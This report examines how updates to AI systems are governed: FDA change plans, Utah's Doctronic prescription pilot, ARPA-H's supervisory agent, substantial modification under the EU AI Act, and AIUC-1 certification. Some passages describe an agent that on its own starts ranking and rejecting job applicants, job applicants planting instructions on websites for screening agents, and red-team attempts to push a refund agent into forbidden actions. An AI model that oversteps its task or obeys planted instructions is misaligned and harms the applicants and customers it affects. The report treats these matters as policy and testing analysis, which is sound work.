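Version B's measured sensitivity is above 87%, but it fails because the test leaves too much doubt about the true figure. Version C shows why a minimum sensitivity is not enough, since a program can reach 100% by flagging everybody, which would send many healthy people to a specialist. Version D is better than B at finding diabetic eye disease, but the plan never mentioned glaucoma.

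The company should keep a record of the training data, the version number, the test results and the person who approved the release, so that an FDA inspector can later check that version A followed the plan. It should also record failed tests, because an inspector who sees only the successful one can't tell how many versions the company tried. If a version's true sensitivity is exactly 87%, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

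### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's chatbot is much closer to an AI agent than the eye program is. It questions patients about a drug they already take and can send a renewal to a pharmacy, a decision that state law reserves for licensed professionals. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, so Doctronic has no federal change plan to follow. The company's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission.

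Utah has not licensed the chatbot either. It relies instead on a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The state expressly declines to endorse the product.

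A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it must pass unclear cases to a doctor. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban, and excluded controlled substances.

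Doctors' supervision was to loosen in three phases. They would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Across 192 drugs, 250 patients is an average of little more than one per drug. The state has since required each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions of its own and get the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before leaving the first phase, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even then, if doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases shows that the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

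The agreement also does not require new tests when Doctronic updates its AI, which is a larger gap for a system that may change. Under Doctronic's safety plan, which is part of the agreement, clinical outcomes are expected to feed back into the AI's training. The Office has to approve amendments to that plan in writing, but a new model that followed the same written procedure might not need an amendment. Doctors could therefore review 250 renewals by one version, and a different version could then issue renewals with less supervision. A change plan like the eye program's would have required the new version to pass a test first.

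### Agreement with doctors as a measure of safety

The Doctronic agreement lists measures of performance, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. In a similar pilot with another company, Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

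A program can meet both of these thresholds while still making the errors that matter most. If doctors would refuse one renewal in 200, a program that approved every request would agree with them 99.5% of the time, which is above both thresholds. But its sensitivity, the share of requests it should stop that it does stop, would be zero. For Nolla Health's pilot, in which an AI diagnoses and treats mild acne, Utah requires at least 95% agreement and also no missed "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, for which the AI must block the request or hand it to a person.

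Doctronic's published results are encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the Office knew of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* describe the system as generally overcautious and report that clinicians agreed with it as often as with each other, but give no figures.

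As part of its case for the pilot, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

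### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgement because the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but spoke for himself, gave Perrone the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association also warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes".

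The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving each renewal. For later phases, officials said the AI must first show consistent safety, but whether it has done so depends on the unstated pass marks.

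The two sides also disagree about how much patient information the AI needs. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests or a doctor's notes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or arrange a video visit before renewing a prescription. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) instead recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to provide the record or have a video visit, and note why they decline. The Office reasoned that a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It added that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval.

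The Office concedes that this comparison is limited because missing information does the most harm in treating chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have. Its main reassurance is that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, since the memorandum names kidney and thyroid tests as useful information that a pharmacy database lacks. The memorandum also proposes blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. For three blood thinners and similar drugs, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill and a doctor's visit at about 90 days.

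Some of the objections changed the pilot. The Office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the Office.

### Liability and the end of the first term

Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The October 2025 agreement contained no insurance requirement, although Doctronic promised to protect the state from claims. The Office's FAQ now describes a stricter rule, under which companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects an injured patient only if the company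 has enough money to pay.

Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal in July 2026, according to Perrone. The agreement's first term ran until October. The Office's FAQ says that continuing would require a new decision, but doesn't record one. On 6 October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots in the state's wider programme, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

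### A second agent to watch the first

A US federal programme called ADVOCATE aims to develop a clinical agent that does have FDA authorisation. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, launched the programme on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The agent is for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H says it would read patients' records, support diagnoses, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. That is much more than Doctronic's chatbot is allowed to do. ARPA-H has since announced the teams receiving contracts.

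ARPA-H is also funding a supervisory agent to monitor clinical agents after deployment. Haider Warraich, who leads the programme, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that this would be the harder part. He wants it to work for any disease and to fill a gap in monitoring AI systems that keep learning.

A supervisor of this kind could complement a change plan, since the plan's tests run before an update and the supervisor would monitor what happens afterwards. How much it adds depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes. If the clinical agent makes a harmful recommendation in one case in 100 and the supervisor independently catches nine out of ten, a harmful recommendation gets through in one case in 1,000. If both rely on the same model and overlook the same symptom, the supervisor may catch very few. The supervisor also needs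 its own change plan, because it will need updates too and each one could change which errors it catches.

### Updates whose effects are hard to predict

A change plan suits the eye program because it gives one of two answers. Sensitivity and specificity, measured for the right groups of patients, cover most of what an update could make worse. An agent can go wrong in many more ways. If an online shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, the new version might be more accurate on ordinary claims but easier to deceive, or it might stop asking for approval before large payments. The developer can describe the replacement in the first part of a change plan but can only guess at its effects in the third, so the tests have to catch every problem, including those nobody thought to look for.

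Advance approval could still work for some of the agent's updates. The shop might list corrections to its returns policy, clearer instructions and lower refund limits as planned changes. Before releasing one, it would test the updated agent on 2,000 past claims with known correct answers, and on a set of attempted frauds that the certifier keeps secret. Even a change that seems only to restrict the agent needs testing, because an agent that can no longer look up orders may start guessing what customers bought. The shop should go back to the certifier if it wants to add a tool, extend the agent's memory or switch to a different model. It would also need its model supplier to promise notice of updates, or it might not know the model had changed.

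Utah's phases are a better starting point for a new model than a prediction. Staff could approve the new version's first few hundred refund decisions before any refunds were paid, check the next thousand afterwards, and then check only a sample. They would repeat this sequence each time the model was replaced. That would be expensive for a shop that changes models every two months, and a few hundred cases would miss rare failures, but it would at least test the version that customers are using.

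Neither method works well for a general-purpose agent, because neither a fixed set of tests nor 250 early cases can represent its work. A certifier could approve some configuration changes in advance, such as a lower spending limit, and check that they took effect. When the model changes, any certified claim about the agent's behaviour should lapse until someone has tested the new version on the tasks the claim covers.

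## How the EU AI Act assesses systems and follows them in use

From 2 December 2027, a company that sells an AI agent in the European Union for screening job applicants will have to assess the agent against the EU AI Act, declare in writing that it complies, and monitor it for as long as employers use it. The Act sets out a common procedure for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, unlike Utah, which negotiated terms for each medical pilot separately. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market its provider, and an employer that uses it a deployer.

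### From intended purpose to CE mark

The provider first classifies the system by its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Article 6(2) also makes a system high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications (point 4(a)). The listed uses fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

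Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. An agent that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Human involvement, such as leaving the final choice to a recruiter, does not affect classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidance.

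A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. The screening agent's provider would have to look for bias in its data, tell employers how accurate the agent is, log what it does, and make sure a recruiter can overrule it.

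Conformity assessment, under Article 43, is the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. Articles 47 to 49 set out the remaining steps before sale, according to the text of the Act in Georgetown University's ETO archive of AI laws. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The provider also applies the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database.

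### Who carries out the assessment

For most uses in Annex III, including employment, the provider assesses its own system under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, and no outsider has to see the result before the product goes on sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

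Other systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The following routes come from the European Commission's *Article 43* (an annotated copy of the provision) and the rules on certificates in Article 44.

| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as employment, education and credit scoring | The provider | None | 2 December 2027 |
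| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body is used | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

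If a biometric system needs outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act) assesses it instead of a notified body.

A notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system. Under Article 44(3), it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. A certificate can last four years, but an agent's model may change every few months, so even where a certificate exists, its value depends heavily on the rules for modifications.

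The screening agent will have no certificate. Its provider makes what ISO/IEC calls a declaration, so an employer that sees the CE mark is relying on the provider's own judgement. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to employment and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until it does, most outside scrutiny of a screening agent will come after it is on sale.

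### Standards, assessors and dates

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but if it follows the standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to show what is wrong.

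CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows it completely can gain a presumption of conformity only for how its organisation works, not for whether a screening agent ranks people accurately or fairly.

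The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more open. This matters because a standard on bias, for instance, could in practice determine how much unequal treatment of applicants the law allows.

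Delays to the standards helped to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates in the table and took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, so parts of the Act already apply, but the duties specific to high-risk systems do not yet apply.

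The Omnibus also attributes the delay partly to slow progress in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products may also assess the AI in them if they have met certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products begin to apply. A new list of codes specifies which technologies a notified body is qualified to assess. The list includes "agentic AI" under emerging technologies, so a body could be designated to assess agents, although the screening agent's provider would not need to hire one.

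Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One sale before the new dates qualifies a whole type and model for this exemption. A company that first sells its screening agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then delay improvements, including those to safety. However, few agents are likely to stay unchanged for long. Recital 177 treats a "significant" change of design as equivalent in substance to the "substantial modification" that requires a fresh assessment, so any doubt about what counts as substantial also makes it unclear when an older system loses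 its exemption.

### What the provider must do after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from deployers, who must monitor the system's operation and inform the provider of risks under Article 26. The original Act required the Commission to issue a compulsory template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their product, but plans will be harder to compare.

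Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a screening agent could therefore count. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. For an agent with a memory, this should mean saving a copy of the memory before clearing it.

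If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. An authority can also act on its own suspicion and, under Article 79, order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days.

The supervising authority depends on who built the model. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a large AI developer that sold a screening agent based on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a recruitment software company that built the same agent on a licensed model.

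All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem. Wrongful rejections are as easy to miss as a refund agent's wrongful refusals, so a good monitoring plan would have recruiters regularly review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the agent's scores.

### When a modified system counts as new

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose. The modified system is legally a new one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats the assessment and its documentation as the Act's way of determining whether a system is still the same system over time.

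That paper also describes providers as having to wait for new certificates after each substantial modification, but this is true only where a notified body is involved. The provider of a screening agent can do the reassessment itself and sign a new declaration as soon as it finishes. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, the provider need not repeat tests for aspects that the change doesn't affect, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

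Providers can avoid a new assessment in two ways by planning changes in advance. The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This approach resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the provider of a screening agent both writes and approves the plan.

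CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment that anticipates many changes costs more at the start but avoids repeated assessments later. The Act does not specify how precise the plan must be. A statement such as "We will update the model from time to time" would cover almost any change without providing a way to check it, so an authority should accept a planned change only if the plan sets measurable limits and the new version has stayed within them.

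### A screening agent through three events

Suppose the screening agent ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In its initial assessment, the provider recorded that the agent's shortlists agree with experienced recruiters' at least 90% of the time, and that its shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women differ by at most three percentage points. These figures are invented, since the Act sets no such limits.

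In the first event, the provider replaces the underlying model. Agreement with recruiters rises to 93%, but the gap between men and women grows to seven points. The agent's purpose has not changed, but it no longer meets the limit on which the provider based its claim of compliance. The agent needs a new assessment unless the initial one planned for the replacement. A plan that allowed new models only within the original limits would not cover this version, which exceeds them. The provider would also have to fix the gap, because a new assessment cannot make an unfair agent compliant.

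The answer is less clear if the new model raises agreement to 93% and narrows the gap to two points. Article 3(23) applies when compliance "is affected" and does not specify that the effect must be harmful. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, is broader, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new software architecture as an example. The Blue Guide's criterion, by contrast, is a new hazard or a higher risk. This is more sensible for clear improvements, because companies would make fewer of them if each one required a full assessment. But a provider can know that a new model is an improvement only after testing it thoroughly, which is much of the work of an assessment.

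The provider may want to test the new model on some real job applicants first. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under safeguards that include a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE notes that sending a random share of users to an updated version of a product already on sale could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The second reading seems right for job applicants, because those in the test group can miss out on a real job.

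In the second event, the agent gains a tool that searches the web for information about each applicant. Its purpose is still to rank applicants, but it now uses data that the provider never assessed, and an applicant could plant instructions to the agent on a personal website. Both changes are directly relevant to the accuracy and security requirements. The provider very probably needs a new assessment unless it planned and tested the tool in the first one. A tool that only looks up free interview slots in a recruiter's calendar would probably not require one. A tool that lets the agent send rejection letters is a harder case, because the rankings stay the same but the recruiter loses the chance to correct them. This change should also count as substantial, since Article 14 requires effective human oversight.

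The result may differ if the employer adds the tool, because under Article 25(1)(b) anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The employer would then have to carry out the new assessment. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing. But according to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about the change, so the company that knows the agent best may never learn of it. CERRE also describes a human resources department that uses the vendor's settings page to change how the system weighs candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor could remove much of this uncertainty by assessing the full range of settings it offers and blocking any others.

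In the third event, the agent's behaviour drifts although the provider has changed nothing. If the agent learns from recruiters' choices, it may begin to favour applicants from certain schools. Such learning is exempt from a new assessment only if the provider determined it in advance, and CERRE reads the exemption as ending when the changes exceed the limits set in the risk assessment. A new assessment therefore seems to have been due once the gap between men and women passed three points. The day that duty began is less clear, because nobody released a new version.

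The applicants may also change while the agent stays the same. If many of them start using AI to write their CVs, the agent may lose its ability to tell good applications from bad ones. A substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", so no new assessment appears to be due, even if the agent's agreement with recruiters falls to 70%. The provider must still monitor the agent and correct problems. If the provider retrains the agent, that could be a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

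Changes elsewhere can have the same effect. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's program scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's program uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan made in advance, the scores become more accurate, but the alarms get worse because they were tuned to the old scores. Neither program has clearly undergone a substantial modification. A screening agent faces the same risk if its model runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier updates it without notice. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information needed for compliance, and the provider should use this agreement to require notice of updates.

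Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates widened the gap between men and women by 0.8 points, none would look serious, but together they would widen it by four. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though it worries about the burden. The definition already partly addresses this problem by referring to the *initial* assessment, so a provider should compare each version with the one it first assessed as well as with the one before.

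The Commission must still issue guidance on substantial modification. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not qualify, similar to those for medical software, and says most routine updates should not qualify. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included its paper, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. The lists would still be useful, but for agents they should refer to test results as well as types of change, because replacing a model can have almost no effect or a very large one.

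### Agents with no single purpose

The screening agent has a purpose to assess, but many companies give their staff a general-purpose agent that can write reports, book travel, search files and, if someone asks, sort job applications. Lawyers and officials disagree about how well the Act covers this kind of agent.

The European Commission considers the existing law sufficient for AI agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category but are covered by the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. It describes these views as "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition might miss agents'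 autonomous actions. The Commission is more convincing on this point, because Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which describes an agent fairly well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that most agents can qualify as AI systems, but says much then depends on how authorities interpret their intended use.

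The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets a system's purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job candidates. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

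*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's classification depends on the field it works in, not its architecture, so a provider should ask what customers will use it for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This prevents a provider from escaping the Act by describing its product vaguely. But a general-purpose agent has many foreseeable uses, and the provider would have to show that it was accurate, fair and properly supervised in every high-risk one. For example, an accuracy figure for "office work" would be weak evidence of how the agent treats job applicants.

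Most providers will therefore probably exclude high-risk uses, clearly and in all their materials. If an employer then licenses the agent and builds a recruiting tool with it, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The employer's status is much less certain if an employee simply asks the agent to compare candidates. *Boiling the Frog* argues that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter applications, the duties fall on the agent's provider. CERRE says it is unclear whether such casual use makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary companies into providers. Under the draft guidelines, the answer would depend partly on what the agent's provider had told its customers.

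*Boiling the Frog* goes further and suggests that the draft guidance could make all general-purpose models high-risk, because the guidance treats AI systems linked in one task as a single system. That reading seems too broad, because the high-risk rules apply to systems with particular purposes and the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

The hardest case for the Act is an agent that enters a high-risk field without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an agent asked by a manager to "get the vacancy filled by Friday" might decide on its own to rank the applicants and reject most of them. CERRE argues that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour, and that a general-purpose system usually has no initial assessment to compare later changes against. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*,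 want oversight to move to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other systems. That software could block access to applicants' files unless someone had approved the agent for recruitment. This would be a better safeguard than wording in sales material, because it would work even if neither the manager nor the agent recognised the task as high-risk.

### One declaration for many instances

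The Act assesses a system for a purpose, not each running instance. If 400 employers use the screening agent, one declaration and one database entry cover all 400 copies, even though each may have its own settings and a memory of its own recruiters' choices. An instance gets a separate legal status only if someone modifies it so much that it becomes a new system, and that person then becomes its provider.

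Monitoring can miss a faulty instance for the same reason that Waymo's average gave little information about construction closures. Suppose 399 instances shortlist 20% of female applicants and one has learned to shortlist only 5%. If each employer receives the same number of applications, the overall rate is still 19.96%. The provider would have to examine results for each employer to find the problem, and a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable estimate.

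Article 26 helps a little, because it requires each employer to monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider could do more by including limits on individual instances in its initial assessment. For example, it might limit what an instance can store in memory and have the software reset any instance whose memory or settings go beyond what the provider tested.

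## AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents with quarterly tests

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells an agent for screening job applicants can assess the agent itself, so an employer that wants an outside assessment has to look for a private certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certificate specifically for agents. A certificate lasts 12 months, during which AIUC tests the agent every quarter. AIUC also provides insurance for certified agents. Its founders see this as a reason to trust the tests, while its critics see it as another conflict of interest.

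### What the standard requires

Schellman (2026), the accounting firm that became the standard's first authorised auditor, says AIUC developed it with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. A consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders also took part. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes the release of 15 July 2026, which has 51 requirements in six categories.

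| Category | Requirements | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customers' data, leaks between customers, passwords and access keys |
| Security | 10 | Deliberate attacks, unauthorised actions, insecure generated code |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts, unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures, approval of changes, logs, telling users they face an AI |
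| Society | 2 | Help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement has one or more controls, which are the specific measures an auditor looks for. Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents that holds the certificate. Some requirements depend on an agent's capabilities, with separate sets for generating text, speech or code and for automating tasks. Others apply to every agent. For example, every certified company needs a policy on how it uses customers' data, which is reviewed every 12 months, according to myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, an unofficial copy of the standard.

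Some controls that a cautious buyer would want are optional. The core controls include restrictions on which tools an agent can call and caps on its transactions, but human approval for sensitive actions and tamper-evident logs are optional. So are monitoring of the agent's outputs across risk categories, human review of high-risk outputs, a way for users to pause the agent, and a quality management system. The EU AI Act requires monitoring, human oversight and quality management for high-risk systems. A screening agent could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate and still break the Act, although AIUC-1 requires its maker to document which laws apply and how it complies.

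Six requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months. The tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, extra risks the company has identified, invented facts, and unauthorised tool calls. They measure behavioural tendencies, so repeated testing is the right kind of evidence.

The society category relies on weaker evidence. Its core controls call for the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Lee and colleagues' chemistry experiment showed that a model's results may reveal little about an agent built on it.

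AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. Early in 2026 it merged some overlapping requirements, and by July it had added two that matter most for coding agents. Under the first, the agent's maker should detect passwords and access keys that users paste in, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and safely store any the agent needs. Under the second, which covers the security of the code itself, the agent should use well-tested methods for logins, guard against common attacks on websites, and check that any software package it recommends exists. The package check helps because a model may invent a package name, and an attacker can then register that name and fill the package with malicious code.

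However, none of the six outside tests specifically covers generated code. Unless the maker lists insecure code among its own extra risks, the certificate may show that a coding agent has safeguards but not how often it writes insecure code.

Frequent revision keeps the tests current, but it means two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. A certificate should therefore state which version of the criteria the assessor used. AIUC advised the FSB that a bank's record of an assessment could include this information.

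### From scoping to renewal

If the online shop wants a certificate for its refund agent, it must first decide what the certificate will cover. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered. If the shop's certificate named only "the refund agent", a bank could not tell whether it covered the version that can make payments.

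AIUC's team then reviews the shop's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and works with the shop to fix any gaps. Next, AIUC attacks the agent in the system that customers use. AIUC's submission to the FSB uses an unauthorised refund as its example of how to gather evidence. The shop would show the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take forbidden actions, open restricted data and decide matters outside its job. These tests help to show whether a persistent customer can get around the limits in the settings.

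An accredited auditor assesses the evidence for the controls. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC and Schellman both say AIUC issues it. The shop receives a report with a full breakdown of the results, the certificate, and a badge for its marketing. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, though Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives a maximum of ten.

AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the shop goes through a full audit again after a year. In between, the shop must have a named person approve important changes and must test the agent before releasing them. The standard's examples of such changes include switching models, adding or removing safeguards, and anything that raises or lowers test performance by 10%. This threshold is loose, because an update that lowers the share of test cases an agent handles correctly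 from 99% to 90% falls below it, even though the agent then makes ten times as many errors.

If a company changes its agent's model just after a quarterly test, outsiders might not test the new model until the next round, almost three months later. AIUC gave the FSB a long list of changes after which a bank should reassess an agent, including new model versions, tools, memory and spending limits. AIUC-1's published requirements do not oblige a certified company to tell AIUC about such changes, although its contract with AIUC might.

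The requirements also contain no rule for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. According to Fin, a company must undergo the quarterly tests to keep its certificate, so a company that refuses a test should lose it. The consequence of a bad result is less clear. AIUC might withdraw the certificate at once or give the shop several weeks to fix the problem, and a bank that relies on the certificate would want to know which.

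### Thousands of tests and no published failure rate

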